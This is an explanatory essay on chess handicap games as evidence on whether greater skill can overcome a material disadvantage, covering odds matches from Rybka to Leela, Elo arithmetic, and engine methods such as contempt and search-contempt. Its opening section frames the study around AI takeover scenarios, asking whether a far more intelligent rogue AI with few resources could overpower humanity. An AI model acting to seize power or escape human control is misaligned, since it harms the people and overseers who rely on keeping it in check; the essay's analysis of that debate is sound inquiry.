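# Chess and Game Handicaps as Evidence on Whether Intelligence Can Overcome a Material Disadvantage

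## The question and how a head start is measured

In a handicap game, the stronger player gives something up before play begins, such as a piece, some minutes on the clock or the first few moves. Players have used handicaps for centuries to make games between unequal opponents more even. Since computers became far better than people at chess and Go, handicap games have also become a quantitative way to study the more general question of who wins when one side thinks far better and the other starts with far more.

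The answer depends on the size of both the difference in skill and the difference in material. A strong adult can give up the queen, the most powerful piece, and still beat a child, but will nearly always lose to an equally strong player at the same handicap. Somewhere between these cases, the handicap makes the game even, and the handicap needed to do this grows with the difference in skill. It is much harder to guess how fast it grows, or whether some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome.

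The question matters for AI takeover scenarios because the AI usually starts with little money, hardware or physical force. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes speakers' reasoning in debates about AI risk, records a recurring argument that a large enough gap in intelligence is sufficient by itself to make an AI uncontrollable. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, points out that humans who caught a rogue AI early would have a huge advantage in resources. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the book leaves open whether such an AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

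### Odds, pieces and engines

Each chess player starts with sixteen pieces: a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. The players take turns moving and capture enemy pieces by landing on their squares. A player wins by checkmate, attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games end in a draw. Both players see the whole board, and the rules involve no dice or other source of chance.

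In chess played at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), a paper on engines for this kind of chess, calls that player the odds giver and the player with the full set the odds receiver. "Knight odds" means the giver starts without a knight, and "queen odds" without the queen. Odds-giving was at its height in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when chess was often a gambling game and masters needed a way to tempt amateurs to bet. The handicap also served as a rating, so an amateur who needed an extra rook to hold their own against a master was a "rook player".

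The usual scale of piece values gives a pawn 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no number, since losing it ends the game. A full set of pieces adds up to 39 points and a set without the queen to 30, so at queen odds the receiver starts with 30% more material. Even trades increase this proportional lead. If the players swap off all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, and the receiver has 50% more. This is why titotal, playing a strong program at queen odds, took every chance to exchange pieces. For the same reason, an odds giver usually does well to avoid exchanges.

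The scale is rough. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), from the project behind Leela Chess Zero, one of the main odds-playing programs, argues that the familiar numbers fit endgames, when few pieces remain, and have little to do with the starting position. Taking the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, it puts a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8. The low figure for the rook makes sense because a rook starts in the corner behind its own pawns and often does little until late in the game. Until then, the receiver gets little use from the extra piece. The amount of skill a missing piece offsets, unlike its point value, depends on who is playing.

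An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, works by search. According to its developers, it tries out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those, scores each resulting position, and chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. There are 20 legal moves at the start of a game and usually more later, so no computer can follow every line very far. Stockfish drops most lines early. Searching 50 half-moves deep, version 15.1 followed an average of about 1.5 moves per turn. The positions an engine examines are called nodes. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, also searches, but it chooses which moves to explore using a neural network trained on games it played against itself.

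### Ratings

The Elo rating measures a chess player's skill. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised it, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000. FIDE Masters are rated around 2300, International Masters around 2400, and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, mostly 2500 or more. Only a handful of people at any time are rated above 2800.

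The difference between two ratings predicts the result. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten, so a player who is 400 points weaker expects 1/11, or about 9%. For a gap of 1,000 points the exponent is 2.5, and 10 to the power 2.5 is about 316. The weaker player's expected score is then 1/317, or about 0.3%: one win, or two draws, in some 317 games.

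The same formula will produce a number for any rating gap, however large. titotal, who estimates a personal FIDE strength of about 1100, calculates a chance of 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200, 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen at 2853, and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3549. The last figure is not a measurement, since nobody has played the games that could confirm it.

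FIDE's tables stop well short of such gaps. FIDE (2023) rounds the stronger player's expected score to 100% once the difference passes 735 points, and for players below 2650 it counts any difference above 400 as 400. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to rate their engine on a human scale, because some human would first have to score a handful of draws and wins against it. Odds games avoid this problem because an engine playing without a rook does lose points to people, so its results can be rated like any other player's.

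The tool for that is the performance rating, which runs the formula backwards: given a score against opponents of known strength, it finds the rating that would have predicted the score. In Jerusalem in November 2025, a version of Leela played 31 games without a rook against people with an average FIDE rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which makes 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The formula predicts 71% for a player about 155 points above the opposition, hence a performance rating of 2321. (FIDE's table, which uses a slightly different curve and rounded scores, would add 158.)

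This figure is also an estimate of the break-even rating, the rating of a human who would score 50% against Leela at that handicap and time control. The estimate is loose, because luck alone could easily move it by a hundred points over 31 games, and because it depends on the choice of opponents. Against the titled players in the same event, Leela's performance was 2417. Leela Chess Zero explains that the program tended to allow early draws by repetition when the opening went badly, which weaker players accepted and stronger ones declined. It estimates the break-even rating at about 2400.

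Many other odds results come from Lichess, a free chess website, and use Lichess ratings, which are on a different scale from FIDE ratings. Lichess uses a newer system called Glicko-2, starts new players at 1500 and has a different population of players. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns against comparing the numbers directly. A rating only measures a player relative to others in the same pool, so adding 300 points to everybody on a site would not change the predicted result of any game there.

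In early 2026, Leela's operators ran a challenge in which the engine gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. For the games at three minutes plus one second per move, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a performance rating of 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com, another large site. The choice of scale therefore changes the rating for the same games by as much as 454 points.

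### Material, time and information

Players write time controls as minutes plus seconds added per move, so 3+2 gives each side three minutes plus two seconds per move. Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions* classifies games by estimated length, which is the starting time plus 40 increments, so a 5+3 game counts as seven minutes. Games under three minutes are bullet (or ultrabullet, if extremely short), those under eight are blitz, those under 25 are rapid, and the rest are classical. FIDE's *Appendix A. Rapid Chess* defines rapid as more than 10 and less than 60 minutes per side, counting 60 increments. A 30+0 game is therefore classical on Lichess but rapid under FIDE's rules. FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player for a rated classical game if either player is rated 2400 or higher.

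Time limits can also be a handicap, and odds games often combine them with missing pieces. In Jerusalem, Leela gave up time as well as a rook. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one computer. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela generally took one to two seconds a move, and the humans had about three minutes for a game that took more than 70 moves on average to win. A short clock hurts the human far more, even if both players nominally get the same time. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added. A win at rook odds in blitz therefore can't be credited entirely to the engine's ability to do without the rook, because the human was also short of thinking time.

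Information is a third kind of resource, and chess odds do not change it because both players see the whole board. In poker and the board game Stratego, players cannot see the opponent's cards or the identity of the opponent's pieces, so a player can have plenty of chips or pieces but little information, or the reverse.

### Perfect and fallible opponents

Whether a player can win from behind also depends on how well the opponent plays with the lead. Chess involves no chance and its games must end, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) calls this result the minimax value and defines a blunder as a move that makes it worse for the player who moves. A player in a lost position cannot improve the minimax value with any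 move, so they can win or draw only if the opponent blunders.

Nobody has computed the minimax value of the full starting position, let alone of that position without a knight or a queen. But strong players regard such large handicaps as lost for the odds giver against best play. If they are right, the odds giver can win or draw only if the receiver makes a mistake, and the results of odds games show how often receivers make such mistakes.

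Computers have worked backwards from finished games to build tablebases, which list the exact result of every position with up to six or seven pieces on the board. Anderson and colleagues used the six-piece tables to check 24.6 million positions from amateur online games and 880,000 from top tournaments, leaving out those in which the player to move was already lost. They measured a position's danger by its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. This predicted blunders better than the player's rating or the time left. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

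A simple model fits their data fairly well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential β, the chance of a blunder is β / (c − (c − 1)β). The best fit for c was about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, the model gives error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%. The data come from nearly empty boards, and a middlegame with a missing rook may behave differently, but the results suggest that the side with less material could win by steering the game into positions where most moves are bad.

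Doing that on purpose means giving up some safety. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the tradeoff with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random, with equal chances, can't be exploited, but also gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. Switching to paper wins every round until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Choosing at random is equilibrium play, which guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent. Throwing paper is exploitative play, which targets a particular opponent's mistakes. In odds games, Leela will retreat a knight to avoid an exchange even though the retreat worsens its position. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish this, but humans often fail to.

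An engine's evaluation also depends on the assumed opponent. Stockfish's scale comes from games it played against itself, and a score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. The Stockfish developers note that a player can win even from a position with a negative score if the opponent is weak.

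## Why ordinary chess engines do badly when they start a piece down

Larry Kaufman, who now runs the Leela odds bots, was staging odds matches more than fifteen years before anyone built an engine for them. Level games between people and computers had stopped being competitive. The chess writer Mark Weeks dates the end of such matches to November 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Soon afterwards Kaufman joined the team behind Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time. In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match*, Kaufman (2008) recalls that the goal was for Rybka to be able to give a grandmaster "pawn and move" in a serious match and win.

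### Odds matches from 2007 to 2020

At pawn-and-move odds, the engine plays Black, so the human moves first. The engine also starts without the pawn in front of its king's bishop, which leaves its king exposed. In larger versions of this handicap, the human makes two or three moves before the engine's first. At exchange odds, the engine starts without a rook and the human starts without a knight. Kaufman valued pawn-and-move odds and exchange odds at about a pawn and a half each, or roughly half a knight.

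Rybka first gave up a single pawn, a different one in each game, and beat the grandmasters Jaan Ehlvest and Joel Benjamin. Other concessions did not help them much. In a July 2007 rematch, Ehlvest had White in every game and a time advantage, and Weeks records three wins for Rybka and three draws. In 2008 Benjamin received draw odds, so every draw counted as a win for him, and he still lost 6–2, according to Kaufman in the forum thread *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (2022). In July 2008 Rybka beat Roman Dzindzichashvili, once among the world's top ten, at pawn and move.

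In 2008, Rybka lost all four games in which it gave knight odds to John Meyer, a FIDE Master rated 2284 (Kaufman, 2008, *Rybka vs Meyer*). With the smaller handicap of a pawn and three moves, it beat him 3–1. The only other person to win a match against Rybka that year was Vadim Milov, a far stronger player rated 2705. He scored half a point in two games without a material handicap, one and a half in two at pawn and move, and two and a half in four at exchange odds (Kaufman, 2008, *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*).

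Komodo, an engine Kaufman co-wrote, took over in 2015. Its first opponent was the grandmaster Petr Neuman. Gersenson (2015) reports in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* that Neuman drew two games at two-pawn odds, then won three in a row by keeping his pawns solid and forcing exchanges. He wanted a more competitive last game, so he took only pawn and move, and lost in 34 moves. Komodo then beat Sergei Movsesian and Victor Mikhalevski. Kaufman writes in *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* that Komodo had by then played 32 games without losing to a grandmaster at exchange odds, at pawn and one or two moves, or at two pawns if the pawn in front of the king's bishop stayed on the board.

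Hikaru Nakamura, the top American player, came closest to drawing a handicap match against Komodo. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) reports that he drew the games at odds of pawn and move, a single pawn, and the exchange, then lost the game he started with several free moves instead of extra material. Kaufman announced the time control of 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*.

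In April 2020 David Smerdon, a semi-retired grandmaster and economist, played a match against the chess engine Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights. According to Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, it was the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster received knight odds from any opponent in rapid chess. About three-quarters of the people who made predictions expected Komodo to win. They had some reason to, since Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon* puts the rating gap at 900 Elo points, which by the rating formula would give Komodo 99.5 points out of 100 in normal games.

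| Match | Handicap | Time control | Engine–human score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka v Ehlvest, March 2007 | One pawn | 45+10 | 5.5–2.5 | Kaufman |
| Rybka v Benjamin, August 2007 | One pawn | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 | Kaufman |
| Rybka v Dzindzichashvili, March 2008 | One pawn, Rybka always Black | 45+10 | 4–4 | Kaufman |
| Rybka v John Meyer, June 2008 | Knight | 30+30 (the usual control for these matches) | 0–4 | Kaufman |
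| Rybka v Dzindzichashvili, July 2008 | Pawn and move | 30+20 | 2.5–1.5 | Kaufman |
| Rybka v Eugene Meyer, August 2008 | Pawn and two moves | 30+30 | 3.5–0.5 | Kaufman |
| Rybka v Milov, September 2008 | None, pawn and move, exchange | 90+30 | 3.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Komodo v Neuman, August 2015 | Two pawns; last game pawn and move | 45+15 | 2–4 | Gersenson |
| Komodo v Movsesian, September 2015 | Pawn and move, exchange | 45+15 | 4.5–1.5 | Gersenson |
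| Komodo v Mikhalevski, January 2016 | Pawn and two moves, exchange, two pawns | 45+15 | 5–1 | *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* |
| Komodo v Nakamura, January 2016 | Pawn and move, one pawn, exchange, free moves | 45+15 | 2.5–1.5 | ChessBase |
| Komodo v Smerdon, April 2020 | Knight | 15+10 | 1–5 | Doggers |

The engines won most of these matches when the handicap was about two pawns or less, but at knight odds they scored one point out of ten. That point came in the first game, when Smerdon blundered the extra piece back in the opening and Komodo won easily once the material was level.

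In the second game Smerdon gave up a pawn to trade queens, and later a second pawn to trade a pair of rooks. In the third, Smerdon gave up a strong bishop to force another trade of queens. By then Smerdon had concluded that the best plan was to simplify "at all costs", even where another move was objectively stronger. The last three games all began with the Stonewall Dutch, an opening in which Black locks the center with pawns, leaving little room for tactics. Smerdon won all three, though slowly, with one taking 103 moves. In this match, then, the human rather than the engine played exploitatively, giving up a little objective value to reach positions where the opponent's main strength mattered less. Each even trade also increased Smerdon's proportional lead and left Komodo with fewer pieces for setting traps.

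### titotal's experiment

The grandmasters' results don't show how much material a weak player would need. The blogger titotal, who has an estimated FIDE strength of about 1100, tried to find out in 2023 by playing Stockfish 14 on Lichess at its highest level. At that level, the engine searched 22 half-moves deep and took up to a second per move.

At queen odds, titotal won the first three games and nine of the first ten, losing only after blundering the queen. titotal used much the same method as Smerdon, leaving nothing unprotected, checking each move for forks (attacks on two pieces at once), avoiding anything clever, and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Stockfish still trapped pieces and won pawns, but it ran out of attacking pieces before it could win back the queen's full value.

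At odds of two bishops titotal lost, won, lost and won. Rook odds were much worse: about 20 straight losses, then a draw, then some 30 more games before the first win. At knight odds Stockfish won every time. titotal converts these results into ratings by asking how strong a player would have to be to win as often against Stockfish from the normal starting position:

| Stockfish starts without | Human's extra material | Human's win rate | Equivalent rating in a normal game |
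|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | about 3549 |
| A queen | 30% | about 90% | about 3900 |

Compared with a starting estimate of one win in 1.3 million, the rook handicap improved titotal's odds of winning by a factor of at least ten thousand, the bishop handicap by a million and the queen handicap by ten million. These numbers are imprecise, since they come from one player who was still learning how to play such positions. Two wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate between 7% and 93%, and nine wins in ten with a rate of about 55% or higher. But the difference between the rook and queen results is far too large to be luck.

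Removing the engine's rook helped titotal less than removing its two bishops, although the usual scale values them similarly, at 5 points for the rook and 6 for the bishops. A rook does little early on, and titotal describes the opening at rook odds as a fight on equal terms. By the time enough trades had opened the board for the rook, most of titotal's lead had gone. Two missing bishops weaken the engine's attack from the first moves. Leela's developers use an opening scale that values the two bishops at 7 pawns and the rook at about 4, which fits titotal's results much better.

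In one of the lost games, titotal was nominally 3 points ahead, with an extra pawn and a rook against Stockfish's knight. titotal saw that moving the rook one square up or down would allow a fork and moved it elsewhere, but Stockfish still won it with a knight check followed by a bishop fork. Only one rook move would have kept the advantage.

### Why the engine chooses the wrong moves

Stockfish's search assumes the opponent will make the best reply at every turn. When it starts without its queen, every line ends badly, because a perfect opponent never gives back the extra queen. The engine therefore picks the line with the least bad score, usually the one that keeps material closest or delays the loss longest. The score doesn't account for how hard the opponent's replies are to find, so a line that fails to any sensible reply can score the same as one that fails only to a single move most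 people would miss.

Kaufman saw the effects as early as the Rybka matches. When behind in material, Rybka often closed the position to make a draw more likely, and in the game it lost to Milov at pawn and move, it made what Kaufman calls "delaying moves" until it was too late for counterplay. A poster in the forum thread *Rybka (without Nb1) vs FM Meyer (ELO 2280) 0-3 (PGN)!* (2008) noticed that Rybka repeated moves at knight odds, which made it predictable. Komodo had the same fault. In its first game with Nakamura, it made an exchange that simplified the draw. In a note on the move printed by ChessBase, Kaufman explains that engines choose moves as if a human will find everything they find, which is a poor assumption in odds games.

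To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose an engine is a rook down and has two moves to choose from.

- Move A trades queens. With best play the engine is then 5 pawns behind and loses in about 60 moves. The human only has to keep trading, and always wins.
- Move B sacrifices two pawns to attack the king. One reply refutes it, leaving the engine 7 pawns behind and lost within 20 moves. After any other reply the engine wins. The human misses the right reply 40% of the time.

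The engine's expected scores are

A: 0

B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

An engine that assumes its opponent will find the right reply compares −5 with −7 and plays A. It gives up four points in every ten games to avoid losing by a wider margin, although chess scores every loss as zero. Both moves have the same minimax value, a loss, so equilibrium play does not favor A. The engine chooses A only because its own evaluation scale rates the resulting position as less bad.

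If the game had started level and A led to a certain draw, A would be worth 0.5 and B still 0.4, so the cautious move would be right. Engines normally face this situation, which is why assuming perfect replies works so well for them. A player who can be sure of a draw should set a trap like B only if it works more than half the time, whereas in a lost position it is worth setting if it works at all. Smaller traps leave the game going when they fail, so a player can try several in one game. If each of three works 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one works in 78% of games (1 − 0.6³).

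Strong human odds givers play this way. Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, beat amateurs after starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen, though he calculated far less than any modern engine. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and that the giver must often accept an even worse position, for instance by sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece.

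Letting an ordinary engine think for longer doesn't fix the problem. titotal gave Stockfish a deeper search and more time and still beat it easily at queen odds. In *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn, knight odds match*, Kaufman reports simulations in which extra time beyond that of a blitz game didn't help Komodo Dragon, Komodo's successor, when it was a knight down. Dragon had used only about half its time in an earlier match, and because of the simulations Kaufman decided to give up even more of its time. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches against grandmasters at knight odds. That is a third of the points, better than Komodo managed against Smerdon but still a clear defeat.

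Contempt helped only in part. It makes an engine less willing to repeat moves, but it carries no information about which positions people misplay. Kaufman set it to 60, or 60% of a pawn, for the pawn-and-move match with Dzindzichashvili, so that the grandmaster could not escape with a draw after losing most of his initial advantage. He set it to 50 for the Milov match, a value he later thought too low. For the Smerdon match, Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, planned a value between 100 and 250, but Komodo lost five of the six games.

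Ordinary engines may also do badly at odds because of how they evaluate positions. Developers tune the evaluation on ordinary chess, in which competent players almost never reach a position with one queen missing and nearly everything else on the board. It may therefore rank such positions badly even against a perfect opponent. Kaufman offers some support for this in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, arguing that the side with less material should avoid equal trades against engines as well as against people. If so, some of the mistakes ordinary engines make at odds don't come from overrating the opponent.

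It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. One reviewer of titotal's post on the forum LessWrong had expected the failure to exploit weak play to matter more than the unfamiliar positions. The reviewer could not tell from later results whether this was right, because the training that produced strong odds-playing versions of Leela dealt with both problems at once.

### An unsuitable opponent

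Either cause is enough to support the main objection to titotal's experiment. titotal was testing how much material an amateur needs against a vastly better player, but Stockfish is vastly better at a different task, beating strong opponents from a level start. titotal partly anticipated this, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by choosing traps to suit the opponent. But titotal still used the queen-odds result to argue that a far more intelligent AI would not obviously defeat humanity. That argument depends a good deal on whether the 90% reflects the limits of skill or the limits of Stockfish.

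Despite this objection, the games still show that an engine can be the best in the world at normal chess and lose to a casual player from a bad enough start. But they give only a lower bound on the disadvantage that greater skill can overcome, and engines built for odds have since raised that bound. The Leela Chess Zero project no longer considers an extra rook a sure win for a master, even in classical chess. In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, one user called the main result of titotal's post "severely undermined" and voted to leave it out of the year's selection. Another agreed that the post was wrong but still liked it, because the argument in the comments had correctly predicted that somebody could build a much better odds player.

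## How Leela was trained to win from a losing position

Ordinary engines do badly at odds because they assume perfect replies and their evaluations come from games that start level. Between 2023 and 2025, volunteers working with Leela addressed both problems by changing how the engine scores positions, then retraining its neural network on odds games, and finally changing its search so that the simulated opponent keeps making mistakes. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman recalls that the bots ran on the first change alone for about a year, that the retrained networks were much stronger, and that the new search brought another major improvement.

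### Contempt

Leela's network estimates the probability of a win (W), draw (D) and loss (L) for every position. It learned these estimates from games against itself, so they assume equally strong players. A mid-2023 version of Leela adjusts them for a stated rating gap, as Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* explains. For the first public knight-odds bot, launched that November, the developers assumed a rating of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*.

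The contempt in Rybka and Komodo was a fixed fraction of a pawn, but Leela's varies with the position. It uses a simple model in which every game ends with some final advantage for Leela, positive or negative. The expected advantage is μ, and s measures how widely the results spread around it. Leela wins if the final advantage is above 1, loses if it is below −1, and draws otherwise:

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s))

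L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

Solving the two equations for s gives

s = 2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)]

A position's sharpness is the square of s, and Ajedrecista gives the full formula in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*. A reply in the thread shows that the simpler ratio WL/D ranks positions in the same order, so a position is sharp when both sides could easily win and a draw is unlikely.

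Two positions with the same engine evaluation can differ a lot in sharpness. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* compares two that Stockfish scores at about −0.5. In one, from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White is down a piece and three pawns, but Black has serious trouble developing the remaining pieces. That position has a sharpness of 1.8, compared with 0.14 for the other.

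Contempt raises μ in proportion to both the rating gap and the sharpness. The table uses invented probabilities for two bad positions and assumes a rating gap that raises μ by an amount equal to the sharpness.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Sharpness | Expected score with contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2% | 36% | 62% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Complicated | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.49 |

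The engine rates the two positions equally without contempt, but contempt makes it rate the complicated one as almost even, and it will give up material to get there. Contempt discourages trades in the same way. When ChessEngineLab removed the queens and rooks from an equal position, the position's sharpness fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which would roughly halve the bonus from contempt.

Sadler shows the effect in normal chess. In Sadler (2024), *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Leela looks for openings against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points lower and finds an outlandish early pawn advance in the Semi-Slav, a well-studied and usually solid defense. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, Sadler says that Stockfish or Komodo would not make good use of such an idea because they would immediately try to reach a worse but holdable endgame.

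The method is crude, though. It assumes weaker players do worse the wilder the position gets, which Sadler points out is not always true. One reader of Sadler's guide lowered the assumed rating from 2700 to around 2000 and found that Leela started moving its king into the open on the fifth move. Contempt also changes only the scores of positions, not the network's suggestions about which moves to examine, so the engine has to search about 10,000 nodes per move before the setting has its intended effect.

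The network had learned from games that began with all the pieces, which caused a further problem in odds games. In the developers' tests, contempt gave reasonable play even without a rook and a knight, but poor play without bishops. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says the network seemed to "hallucinate" the missing bishops back onto the board, so it neglected the pawns that were weak without them. The best contempt settings hardly changed as the handicap grew. The developers took this to mean that contempt mostly helped by producing sensible openings and avoiding forced exchanges, whatever the size of the deficit.

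### Networks trained a piece down

Besides the three probabilities, a Leela network produces a probability for each legal move, which guides where the search looks first. In 2024 several volunteers began retraining existing networks so that both outputs would fit odds chess. According to Marcogio9, the first such network learned from knight-odds games between the contempt version of Leela and an engine that imitated strong human players.

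The imitation engines included two versions of Maia, a network with Leela's design that was trained on human games from Lichess to predict what a person would play rather than to find the best move. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts the human move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish. The training opponents therefore imitated people only roughly, but their errors were much closer to human ones than those of a second copy of Leela would have been.

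Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, explains in Kaufman's thread that White always plays a piece down in them and Black always plays like a human. The network therefore learns to play at odds when it is White's turn and to predict human moves when it is Black's. During a game, its move probabilities for the opponent include the mistakes a person is likely to make, and the search can favor positions where such mistakes are common.

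Training on one color makes Leela weaker when it plays Black. In spring 2025, the queen-odds bot performed about 160 Elo points worse with Black than with White. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, connects this difference with the one-sided training. But some of it must come from moving second, which the Leela developers had estimated to be a disadvantage of about 100 points in odds chess.

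The first of these networks needed about 100,000 training games, and later ones used 400,000 or more. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program whose method Leela copies, played 44 million games to learn chess from nothing. The odds networks needed far fewer because they started from networks that already played extremely well. Kaufman thinks training one from scratch would take millions of games, though the result might eventually be stronger.

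Retraining fixed much of what contempt could not. The new networks could handle several missing pieces, including both bishops, and found reasonable moves after searching fewer nodes. Kaufman also compares two bots from early 2026. The one that gives up its queen for a knight had no network of its own, so it used one trained for rook odds. The one that gives up both knights had its own network and did almost as well against people in early games, although Leela Chess Zero rates the two-knight handicap as slightly larger. The comparison suggests that training at one handicap does not fully carry over to another, but the evidence is weak because the two kinds of position also differ in other ways.

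General chess strength still helps. In December 2025 the queen-odds bot switched to a retrained version of a larger Leela network, and it gained about 50 Elo in Kaufman's tests against other bots.

### Search-contempt

The retrained networks had an odd weakness: past a certain point, more search made them play worse. The reason lies in how Leela searches.

Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the engine adds the result to the running average for every move along the path. When the visits run out, Leela normally plays the move with the most visits.

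A rule known as PUCT decides which move each visit follows. At a position s, it picks the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the move's average result so far for the player making it. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, N(s,a) is the number of visits the move has had, and the sum runs over all moves b from the same position. The constant c sets how much the engine explores. U is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The search therefore follows P at first and later concentrates on the moves with the highest Q.

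PUCT also chooses the opponent's moves. With few visits, the simulated opponent plays the moves to which the network gives a high probability, which for an odds network are human moves. With many visits, the search finds the opponent's best reply and spends nearly all its visits on it. The simulated opponent then plays like a very strong engine, so every trap appears to fail and Leela plays like an ordinary engine in a lost position. To prevent this, the operators had to limit the search to around 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The limit is lower at larger handicaps because Leela needs a weaker opponent to have a chance, so improving the simulated opponent's play becomes harmful after fewer nodes.

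Joshi removed the need for these limits by treating the two players differently. On Leela's own turns in the tree, PUCT works as before. On the opponent's turns it works only until the position has received a set number of visits, N_scl. The engine then freezes the number of visits each reply has had, N_scl(s,a), and on every later visit picks the reply at random with probability

P(s,a) = N_scl(s,a) / N_scl

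After that, the simulated opponent keeps choosing each reply as often as before, however badly the reply turns out. If N_scl is infinite, the method is the same as ordinary search.

In the earlier example, a rook-down engine can trade queens and certainly lose, or sacrifice two pawns for an attack that only one reply refutes. Suppose N_scl is 40 and that, of the first 40 visits to the position after the sacrifice, 24 follow the refutation and 16 follow losing replies. In an ordinary search of 20,000 nodes, nearly all later visits would go to the refutation, so the sacrifice would have an expected score near 0, no better than trading queens. Search-contempt keeps the losing replies' share of visits at 16/40, so the sacrifice keeps an expected score of about 0.4 and Leela plays it. The later visits improve Leela's own moves after each reply, including those that punish the mistakes.

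Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, Leela's wins fell by more than a quarter when the search went from 800 to 20,000 nodes. With search-contempt, the same increase helped a great deal, because Leela's side of the search improved while the simulated opponent stayed equally weak. Joshi does not name the opponent or give the number of games, so the exact percentages may not mean much, but the two methods' results changed in opposite directions, as the explanation predicts.

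If the percentages count as scores, search-contempt added about 160 Elo at 800 nodes, and its result at 20,000 nodes was about 365 Elo better than the best result for ordinary search. The smaller figure is close to the gain of about 150 that Joshi reports for the Leela bots against people online. The larger figure probably overstates the benefit against humans, because people may resemble the simulated opponent less than Joshi's test opponent did, and because online the bots share a computer among many games.

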